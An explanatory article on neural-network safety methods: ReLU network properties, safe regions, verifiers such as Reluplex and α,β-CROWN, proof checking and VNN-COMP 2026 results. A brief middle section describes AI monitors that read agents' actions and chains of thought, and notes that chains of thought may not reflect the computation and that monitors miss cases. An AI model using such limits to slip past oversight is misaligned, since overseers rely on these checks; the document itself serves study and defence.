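# Safe-region constraints, property verification and AI monitoring for neural networks

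## Neural networks, properties and safe regions

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers don't set the weights by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the function's outputs roughly match a large set of examples. This works very well for tasks that nobody knows how to program directly, such as recognising a road sign in a photograph. But because the weights come from training, no engineer has written down what the network will do with an input outside the examples, and for all but the smallest networks, nobody can work it out by reading the weights.

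Engineers try to keep neural networks safe in three broad ways. They can try to prove that a network has a precisely stated property before anyone relies on it. They can keep its inputs, outputs or actions inside a region they have declared safe. Or they can have a second AI system monitor it and raise an alarm. These methods developed in rather separate fields (formal verification, control engineering and, more recently, chatbot safety), and they give quite different kinds of assurance.

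### What a network computes

Much of the research on proofs concerns ReLU networks. Such a network arranges its numbers in layers, and the first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel or the speed of an aircraft. To get a number in the next layer, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the description of an early verifier, write this as

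Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ its list of constants. Designers usually leave the ReLU off the last layer, so that outputs can be negative.

Without the ReLU, all the layers together would amount to one big weighted sum. With it, the function consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, and training can put the kinks anywhere. A made-up network with one input x and three ReLUs shows why this matters:

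y = 100·ReLU(x − 0.50) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.51) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.52).

Up to x = 0.50, every term is zero. The output then rises to 1 at x = 0.51 and falls back to 0 at x = 0.52. Beyond that, the three terms cancel exactly, so the output stays at 0. Suppose an output above 0.5 is dangerous. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets eleven zeros, yet every input between 0.505 and 0.515 gives a dangerous output. A hundred tests at random points would miss the dangerous inputs about 37 percent of the time.

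More inputs make this much worse. If a bad region spans a hundredth of the range of each of five inputs, it fills one ten-billionth of the whole space. Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small five-input networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Earlier certification work on that system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if each encounter supplied a hundred test points, spread evenly over the space (real encounters would not be), the simulations would have about a 1.5 percent chance of hitting a bad region of that size. Katz and colleagues regard simulation on this scale as insufficient to prove that faults are absent.

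A test score also depends on which inputs the testers collected, so it may not predict accuracy on other inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, describes a road-sign network that correctly classified 96.45 percent of German test images. It correctly classified only 81.50 percent of Chinese images, even though these were restricted to the types of sign found in both collections.

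Small changes to familiar inputs can do similar damage. One image classifier in the same report gets 83.54 percent of its test photographs right. A verifier could prove for only 66.04 percent of the test photographs that the answer would stay right if every colour value moved by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58 percent. That leaves roughly 11 percent on which the network is correct but some tiny alteration would presumably make it wrong. Test scores estimate average performance on inputs of the same kind quite well, but an attacker or unusual conditions over an airport can produce inputs that are not typical.

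### Properties

A property states that the output satisfies some condition for every input in a region, whereas a test score is an average over a sample. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes a property as a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ defines the input region and Ψ is the output condition. A verifier checks whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ, where N is the network. For the three-ReLU network above, the property "for every x from 0 to 1, y is at most 0.5" is false, because x = 0.51 is a counterexample. The property becomes true if the input region is narrowed to x from 0.6 to 1.

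A more useful example comes from collision avoidance. When the other aircraft is far away, the network must not advise a turn. To turn that sentence into a property, somebody has to put numbers on it. Each ACAS Xu network takes in a distance, two angles and two speeds, and computes five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The lowest score wins. In one version of the property that Katz and colleagues checked, the input region contains every situation in which:

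- the other aircraft is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away;
- it lies at least 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) to one side of the nose;
- it flies in almost exactly the opposite direction, to within a third of a degree;
- the aircraft's own speed is between 100 and 1,200 feet per second, and the other's is at most 1,200.

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for the one network they checked. The formal property is much narrower than the English version. An aircraft just as distant but crossing at a right angle falls outside the region, so the proof does not cover it.

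The photograph figures above concern local robustness, the property researchers study most. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define it for a network that gives each input x a score fᵢ(x) for every class i. For an input x₀ whose correct class is y, the input region is every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. The output condition is that the margin f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) is above zero for every wrong class i, so the network labels every input in the region correctly. Each such property covers only the region around one photograph, so the next photograph needs its own proof.

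### Safe regions

A safe region is a set of inputs, outputs or states that someone has declared acceptable, and a mechanism tries to keep the system inside it. "Safe" here means only "declared acceptable", so accidents can still happen inside a badly chosen region.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that controls a machine. The input set contains the machine's valid states, the output set contains control actions known in advance to be unsafe, and verification checks whether the network maps any valid state to an unsafe action. *LEVIS* (2024) instead fixes the output condition and searches for the largest input region over which a verifier can confirm it. In the three-ReLU example, if outputs up to 0.5 are allowed, the safe region between 0 and 1 has two pieces, from 0 to 0.505 and from 0.515 to 1. An engineer who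 knew this could keep using the network as long as its inputs stayed out of the gap.

A moving system can be in an acceptable position now and still be unable to avoid an unacceptable one later. A car heading for a wall at motorway speed cannot stop in time once it is one metre away. Control engineers therefore look for invariant sets, which are regions that a system can stay inside indefinitely if it is suitably controlled.

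### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find an input that violates it. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness slightly more strictly, also requiring every counterexample to be genuine.

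A crude but sound method can find an upper bound for each term of the three-ReLU formula separately and add the bounds. For x from 0.6 to 1, the terms are at most 50, −18 and 48, so the method can guarantee only that y is at most 80. The true output is 0 throughout that range, but the method can't prove even that y stays below 0.5, so it returns "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, does the same when it finds no counterexample and its bounds are too loose to prove the property. A sound but incomplete tool can therefore mislead a user who takes "unknown" as a sign that the network is faulty.

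An unsound tool can make the more dangerous error of returning "proved" for a network that has a failing input. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network at many points, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and returns "holds" if the resulting range excludes a violation. Its description in the competition report calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", which seems fair because the tool can miss a spike between the sampled points, just as the tester with eleven inputs did.

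Soundness and completeness are properties of a method, and the program that implements it may lack them. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete, but they ran it with rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that soundness is then no longer guaranteed. A complete method will eventually give an answer, but it may take impractically long. The verifier Katz and colleagues built timed out on one property that covered a very large input region.

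Checking a verifier for false proofs is difficult because nobody knows the right answers to hard questions in advance. In the competition, a wrong "holds" is detected only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. To address this, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to fail at inputs the researchers chose, and kept the 206 failing inputs that strong automated searches could not find. Three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, returned "verified" for some of these networks. Two of the three did so because of a shared software library, whose code was written as if two settings of one type of layer were always equal. The library's developers have since corrected it.

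### Language models, agents and chains of thought

The properties so far concern short lists of numbers. Many of the systems that people now worry about work with text.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, which is how chatbots build their answers one piece at a time.

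An agent is a model, now usually a language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. The surrounding software feeds the result of each action back to the model, which then produces the next action. A mistaken action can therefore take effect before anyone has read it.

The chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts. It often improves answers to hard problems and gives an overseer something to read. Nothing forces the text to match the computation that produces the answer, so it is useful but incomplete evidence of that computation.

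### Where a safeguard can act

The earliest check takes place before use, when a verifier examines the finished network without changing it. The result holds as long as the network and the stated region stay the same. If the developers retrain the network, they need a new proof.

Engineers can also build a constraint into the network itself. If they add a final step that replaces y with the smaller of y and 0.5, the three-ReLU network meets the output condition for every input, and nobody needs a verifier to establish it. This limits the size of the network's error near x = 0.51 but does not remove it, because the network now gives 0.5 there instead of 0.

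Other safeguards act while the system runs. An input check could reject any x between 0.505 and 0.515 and pass the decision to a person or a simpler program. A check on states or actions predicts what would happen next. For example, a safety filter changes a command only when the command would take the machine out of its safe region. The filter needs a reasonably accurate model of how the machine and its surroundings behave, and a safe command to substitute.

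Finally, a second AI system can read the first system's inputs, outputs, actions or chain of thought, and flag or stop anything it classifies as unacceptable. Some writers call this an AI guardian. It can monitor almost any behaviour one can describe, but it is also trained, so it will miss some bad cases and flag some harmless ones.

Safeguards differ greatly in how formally their conditions must be stated. A proof, an output constraint and a safety filter all require a condition that a program can evaluate, such as a limit on a distance in feet. For input checks, an engineer can either write down permitted ranges or train a detector on examples of normal data. An AI monitor can learn from labelled examples or follow a plain-language instruction such as "flag any attempt to delete the log files". This flexibility matters most for language models, because there is no known formula for properties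 such as "harmful medical advice".

Researchers have still tried to prove properties of networks that process language. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, has two small networks that classify sentences. One deals with users asking whether they are talking to a machine, the other with medical queries. The benchmark's designers reworded each relevant sentence many times and used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists in a 30-dimensional space. The property to be proved is that the network labels every point in the box correctly. A network with this property could screen messages before they reach a larger chatbot. However, the proof covers only the box, and a user may well phrase the question in a way that falls outside it.

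## How a property of a trained network is proved

A property covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't test them one by one. Instead, it searches for a counterexample and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

One small network is enough to show the main methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

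The property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. This is true because the largest possible output is 2, but some methods cannot prove it.

### Searching for a counterexample

The verifier negates the output condition and checks whether any permitted input gives y above 2.5. Solvers return SAT (satisfiable) if such a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none exists, which means the property holds. Ladner and colleagues explain that every specification file in the annual verifier competition likewise defines a counterexample. For an image classifier, a counterexample is any image in the region that the network assigns to a wrong class, and the file lists each wrong class as a separate alternative. One such image disproves robustness, so a proof must rule out every alternative.

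If a network had no ReLUs, the search would be easy. All the conditions would be linear, meaning limits on weighted sums, and linear programming (the standard method for such problems) copes with very large numbers of them. A ReLU isn't linear, but it has only two modes: active, when its input is positive, and inactive, when its input is negative and its output is zero. Once the verifier assumes a mode for every ReLU, what remains is an ordinary linear problem. The example has four such cases:

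- With both ReLUs active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only h₁ active, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- With only h₂ active, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- With neither active, y = 0.

No case reaches 2.5, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. One collision-avoidance network from the previous section has 300 ReLUs, which means up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

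### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early attempt to avoid most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear problems. Simplex starts with a trial value for every quantity and fixes violated limits one at a time, until all the limits are met or it reaches one that no adjustment can satisfy. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two quantities, its input and its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would produce for that input. It then fixes mismatched pairs in much the same way as violated limits.

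They illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. The run goes roughly as follows:

1. All quantities start at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the solver raises one of them to 0.5.
3. That ReLU now has an output of 0.5 and an input of 0, which is inconsistent, so the solver raises its input to 0.5.
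4. This forces x to 0.5 and the other ReLU's input to −0.5. The other ReLU's output is already 0, as it should be, so everything fits.

The solver has found the solution x = 0.5 without fixing either ReLU as active or inactive. It splits the problem into those two cases only when repairs to one pair keep failing. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs.

The solver also reduces the search in two other ways. First, it keeps calculating tighter limits for each quantity. If a ReLU's input must be always positive or always negative within these limits, the solver doesn't need to split that ReLU. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10 percent of the ReLUs because the tighter limits settled the rest. Second, the solver identifies which split led to a contradiction. If it has made eight splits and a contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo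 the last three at once. On eight simple test queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

### Why the worst case stays hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no shortcut of this kind is likely to make it fast to solve for every network. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution when the answer is yes. Searching for a counterexample is in NP because a computer can check a proposed input by running it through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

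The proof shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle consists of n clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them together. Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, so "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ they build

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

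which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the c values, and the total reaches n only if every clause is true. A verifier that could say whether the total can reach n would have solved the puzzle.

This works only if the inputs are exactly (or nearly) 0 or 1. At x = 0.5, both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" would count as true, although they contradict each other. Katz and colleagues therefore add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this constraint fails to exclude x = 0.5, where the expression equals 0. The theorem still holds, because the constraint can be replaced by one requiring ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0. That expression equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so the new constraint allows only x = 0 and x = 1.

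NP-completeness describes the worst case. On some networks, every known complete verifier takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs. A particular network may be much easier to verify, and much of the later research has tried to determine whether each ReLU is active or inactive, for as many ReLUs as possible, before splitting the rest into cases.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A different approach hands the whole problem to a commercial optimiser. The encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives each ReLU a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. If z is the number going into the ReLU, h the number coming out, and l and u are known lower and upper limits on z, the conditions are

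h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first and third conditions force h to equal 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The four conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and everything apart from the switch is linear. Solvers for mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, can then search over the switch settings.

Many ReLUs need no switch. *SART* (2026) sorts ReLUs by the lower and upper limits on their inputs, l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. An ordinary linear condition is enough in both cases. A ReLU needs a switch only if its input range includes both positive and negative values, and researchers call such a ReLU unstable.

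The limits also affect the speed of the search. Optimisers usually begin by letting each switch take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem linear and gives a first bound. In the worked network, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the last two conditions become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding them removes the switch and leaves h ≤ z/2 + 1. Looser limits give a weaker bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with an older one that replaces both u and −l by the larger of the two. For a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 3, this encoding allows h up to 0.75 when z = 0, while the older one allows up to 1.5.

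### Bound propagation

Verifiers must solve many linear programmes to cover every case, which is slow. Bound propagation is a faster way to get bounds. In its simplest form, the verifier carries an interval forward through the network. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5.

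The bound is loose because the interval method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. For h₁ to be 2, x₂ must be 1, and for h₂ to be 2, x₂ must be −1, so they cannot both be 2. The method ignores this when it adds the two numbers.

Linear bounds keep some of it. The verifier encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, and then every later quantity has limits that are weighted sums of the inputs. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over its input range:

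h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −2 and u = 2 this is again h ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the bound accounts for the fact that x₂ can't increase both ReLUs at once. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3, which is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5. A linear-programming solver using the same lines would also give 3, because the lines allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where their real values are both 1.

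CROWN, a widely used method of this type, works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU there by one of its lines, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It then finds the extreme value by setting each input to one end of its range. The method needs l and u for every ReLU, and it gets them by treating each ReLU's input as the output of a smaller network. Most of the work is multiplying tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

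### Tuning the lower lines

The upper line is fixed once l and u are known, but the lower line can vary. Any line h = α·z with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so h ≥ α·z is a sound bound for every such slope. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used this freedom in a method now known as α-CROWN. The method starts from a set of slopes, computes how the final bound would change if each slope moved a little, and adjusts all the slopes in the direction that improves the bound. This is gradient ascent, which is closely related to the procedure that trains networks. The verifier can stop at any step because the bound is valid throughout.

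Slope tuning does nothing for the property y ≤ 2.5, because y adds the two ReLUs with positive weights and an upper bound on y uses only the upper lines. But suppose an engineer also wants to know that y never falls below −0.5. That calls for the lower lines, which give

y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂).

With both slopes at 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. With both at ½ it is x₁, and the bound is −1. With both at 0 the bound is 0, which is exact and proves the property. Gradient ascent moves the slopes toward 0.

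In networks with more layers, the slopes also determine l and u for the later ReLUs, and tighter limits lower the upper lines too. A standard linear-programming solver keeps l and u fixed while it optimises the output. Xu and colleagues show that their method can reach a tighter bound than such a solver because it also tightens l and u, even though it solves each individual problem less thoroughly.

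### Branch and bound

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classes intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN together as sound but incomplete methods. Branch and bound turns such a method into a complete one by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. The verifier

1. computes a bound for the whole region and stops if it proves the property;
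2. otherwise picks an unstable ReLU and splits the region into a part where it is active and a part where it is inactive;
3. bounds each part, and discards those where the property is proved;
4. splits the remaining parts again, until none is left or one of them yields a counterexample.

A split helps because the ReLU is exactly linear on each side, so the verifier no longer needs the loose lines for it. In the example, the verifier might split on h₁ first. Where h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so that part is finished. Where h₁ is active, the bound is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so that part needs a second split, on h₂.

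| Part of the region | What y is there | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | h₂ | 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ | 2 |

All three maxima are below 2.5, which proves the property. The verifier checked three parts, while plain enumeration would have checked four. The saving can be far greater in large networks, because when a bound proves the property for a part early, the verifier can skip every case inside it.

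The choice of which ReLU to split has a large effect on verification time. A common rule, BaBSR, gives each unstable ReLU a score that estimates how much splitting it would improve the bound. A more careful rule, FSB, computes rough bounds for the best few candidates before choosing. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two rules on an image classifier, using the same bounding method. The average time per property was 226 seconds with BaBSR and 118 seconds with FSB.

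A verifier can also cut the input box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes this method. Cutting the example at x₁ = 0 gives each ReLU an input range from −2 to 1 on the left and from −1 to 2 on the right. The linear bound on y is then about 1.33 on the left, which proves the property for that half, and about 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x₂ = 0 fixes one ReLU as active in each quarter, and the bound becomes exactly 2.5 in both, just low enough to prove the property.

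Smaller boxes always tighten the lines, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting the input ranges works well for a controller with half a dozen inputs. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split on ReLUs instead.

If time runs out, the worst bound among the parts is still a sound bound for the whole region. After the single cut at x₁ = 0, for example, the verifier could already guarantee that y is at most 2.67.

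### What beta-CROWN adds

Splitting on a ReLU also restricts the inputs. In the part where h₁ is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. Plain bound propagation makes the ReLU linear but doesn't enforce this condition, so it computes the bound over the entire box, including inputs outside that part.

In the part where both ReLUs are active, both slopes are fixed at 1, so the lower limit on y becomes 2x₁, whose minimum over the box is −2. But x₁ can't be negative in this part, so the true minimum is 0. (The bound of 0 from before the split still applies, so the error does no harm in such a small network.) In general, such errors loosen the bounds and cause needless further splits, and they can even make the search incomplete. Xu and colleagues proved that a verifier using only these bounds can split every ReLU and still be undecided, partly because it may not detect that two assumptions contradict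 each other and leave a part with no inputs. They solved this by calling a slow linear-programming solver when the search got stuck.

Wang and colleagues found a way to put the forgotten conditions into the bound itself. They attach a multiplier β, which must not be negative, to each split. For the part where both ReLUs are active, the expression becomes

2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

Inside the part, both brackets are at least 0, so subtracting them cannot increase the expression. Its minimum over the whole box is therefore a sound lower bound on y in that part. The bound is −2 with both multipliers at 0, as before, and improves to −1 with both at ½. With both at 1, all the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and every permitted value of either gives a valid bound.

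The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory splits. Suppose the network had a third ReLU with input x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the verifier assumed that this ReLU was active and h₁ was inactive. No input can satisfy both assumptions. The verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂) to its lower bound, because x₁ + x₂ is assumed to be negative, and subtract β(x₁ + x₂ − 1), because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is assumed to be positive. Together, these changes add β to the bound. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound rises without limit, which shows that the part is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete without needing a linear-programming solver.

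The practical gain is mostly speed. On one image classifier, with an hour allowed per property, the method took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3 percent of properties. An older branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programming took 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36 percent. The older tool examined about 1,000 parts per property and the newer one about 208,000, so the time per part fell from more than two seconds to less than a thousandth of a second. The comparison is approximate because the older figures came from that tool's developers, not from a rerun on the same machine. Still, hardware settings alone can hardly explain a gap this large, and much of it presumably arises because the GPU can bound thousands of parts at once.

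The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN, and it adds cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that rule out impossible combinations of values allowed by the straight lines. Another technique discards pieces of a part before splitting it. In the right half of the example, the linear bound is y ≤ (4/3)x₁ + 4/3, so a counterexample would need x₁ above 0.875, and the verifier can ignore everything below that. The developers say their version of this technique cut problem size and running time by over half on one family of control problems, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

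### Training a network that is easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Suppose a network sends its input x, between −1 and 1, to two identical ReLUs, multiplies one result by w and the other by −w, and adds them. The output is always 0, but interval bounds only place it between −w and w, so they can prove that the output is at most 1 when w = 1 but not when w = 10. Ordinary training doesn't favor the smaller w, because it adjusts weights only to reduce the errors on its examples, and both versions make the same errors.

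Certified training gives it a reason. Training minimises a number called the loss, which is large when the network's outputs are wrong. At each step, certified training also computes bounds on the outputs over a small region around each example and works out what the loss would be if the outputs took the worst values that the bounds allow. The quantity to minimise is then typically a mixture:

(1 − κ) × (loss on the example itself) + κ × (loss at the worst values allowed by the bounds),

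where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. Bound propagation consists of sums, products and ReLU-like steps, so the training procedure can calculate how each weight affects the bounds and adjust it accordingly. In the toy network this pushes w towards 0. In a real classifier it tends to shrink the ranges of values inside the network and leave fewer unstable ReLUs, so a verifier has less to split.

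The bounds must be quick to compute, since training computes them millions of times. Training is a natural use for methods that are too loose to verify an ordinary network, and Xu and colleagues mention this use as a particular strength of fast linear bounds. CORA, one of the verifiers in the competition, can train networks in a similar way with zonotopes. These are many-sided shapes that, unlike intervals, capture some of the dependence between quantities.

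Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, because keeping the bounds tight around every example limits how closely the network can fit the examples themselves. A larger κ makes this worse. The trained network still needs to be verified, because a low loss shows only that the bounds were good on average around the training examples.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

A verifier is a large, heavily optimised program, and a bug or rounding error can make its "holds" result wrong. Cutting the input box gave a bound of exactly 2.5, where a rounding error in the last decimal place could change the result. In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error as it accumulated and restored the original equations when it grew too large. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that an attacker could exploit a verifier's bugs and rounding errors.

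Some developers control the rounding directly. The developers of PyRAT, another competition entrant, say it remains sound under rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Proving all of the verifier's code correct would be a more general solution, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this often intractable for software this complex. Proof production avoids the problem by having the verifier write out its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program, the proof checker, can go through step by step, so users need to trust only the checker.

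If the answer is SAT, the proof is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. Rounding can still cause disputes. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another could "refute" it, with both counted as right. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 the input must lie exactly in the region. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

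An UNSAT answer needs more. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) uses a proof tree that copies the verifier's own splits. At the end of each branch, the proof must show that the remaining linear conditions contradict each other, and a short list of multipliers is enough for this. In the example, where both ReLUs are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0, h₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0, h₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0,

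with y above 2.5. If the checker multiplies each equation by 1 and adds them, it gets y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is above 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so the left side must be more than 0.5. It can't also be 0, and the branch is closed. The entire proof for this branch is the list (1, 1, 1).

This works because of the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear conditions. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) states it for equations A·x = 0, where x stands for all the quantities in the network and each has a lower and an upper limit. If no x within the limits satisfies the equations, there is a list of multipliers w such that wᵀ·A·x is below 0 for every x within the limits. Such a list proves there is no solution, because a solution would make wᵀ·A·x equal 0. (Reversing the signs in the example to −1, −1, −1 puts it in this form.) The verifier may need a long search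 to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add to confirm that they work.

The branch where h₁ is active and h₂ inactive closes with the list (1, 1, 0). In the last branch, where h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, so the contradiction also requires that h₂ is at most 2. This bound follows from x₁ − x₂ being at most 2, but only through the ReLU, so adding up linear equations can't establish it. The verifier records such a step as a lemma, and the checker confirms that it follows one of a few permitted rules. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) works through similar proofs, in which the verifier derives lemmas before it reaches the contradiction. The complete proof for the example has two splits, three lists of multipliers and one lemma.

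Real proofs can be huge because they grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of ReLUs (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Storing one may take a great deal of memory even for a small network. This is expected of an NP-complete problem, where a "yes" (some input violates the property) always has a short proof, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of a "no" (no input does).

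The checker can also reject a proof of a true property because rounding has made a multiplier somewhere in the tree inaccurate. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* suggests passing the faulty branch to a slower solver that produces its own proof, then inserting that proof into the tree. Such a rejection therefore causes extra work but does not make the verification unsafe, provided that the checker itself is correct.

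That proviso has led to work on the checker. The checker was at first part of Marabou, the verifier that much of this work relies on. Researchers have since written one in a language that lets them both run the program and prove it correct, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes this as the first certified proof checker for neural networks. The paper notes that newer verifiers, which give probabilistic guarantees, do not yet have a comparable way to certify their proofs.

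## What verifiers can and cannot prove today

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a contest called VNN-COMP. Its results are the best available record of how the methods in the previous section perform in practice, although nearly all the networks tested are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### The 2026 competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75 percent of its guesses are right. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the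 points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the participants chose these benchmarks by vote. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool, which came ninth:

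| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner solved 94 percent of the instances, but this figure depends heavily on which instances people submitted. Almost a third come from safeNLP, whose two sentence classifiers are tiny, and without that benchmark the winner solved 91 percent of the rest. Several image benchmarks exclude properties that a simple method could already prove, which lowers the figure.

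SuperSimple, which doesn't use branch and bound, found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. A basic search can often find a fault if a network has one, so branch and bound seems to matter mostly for proofs.

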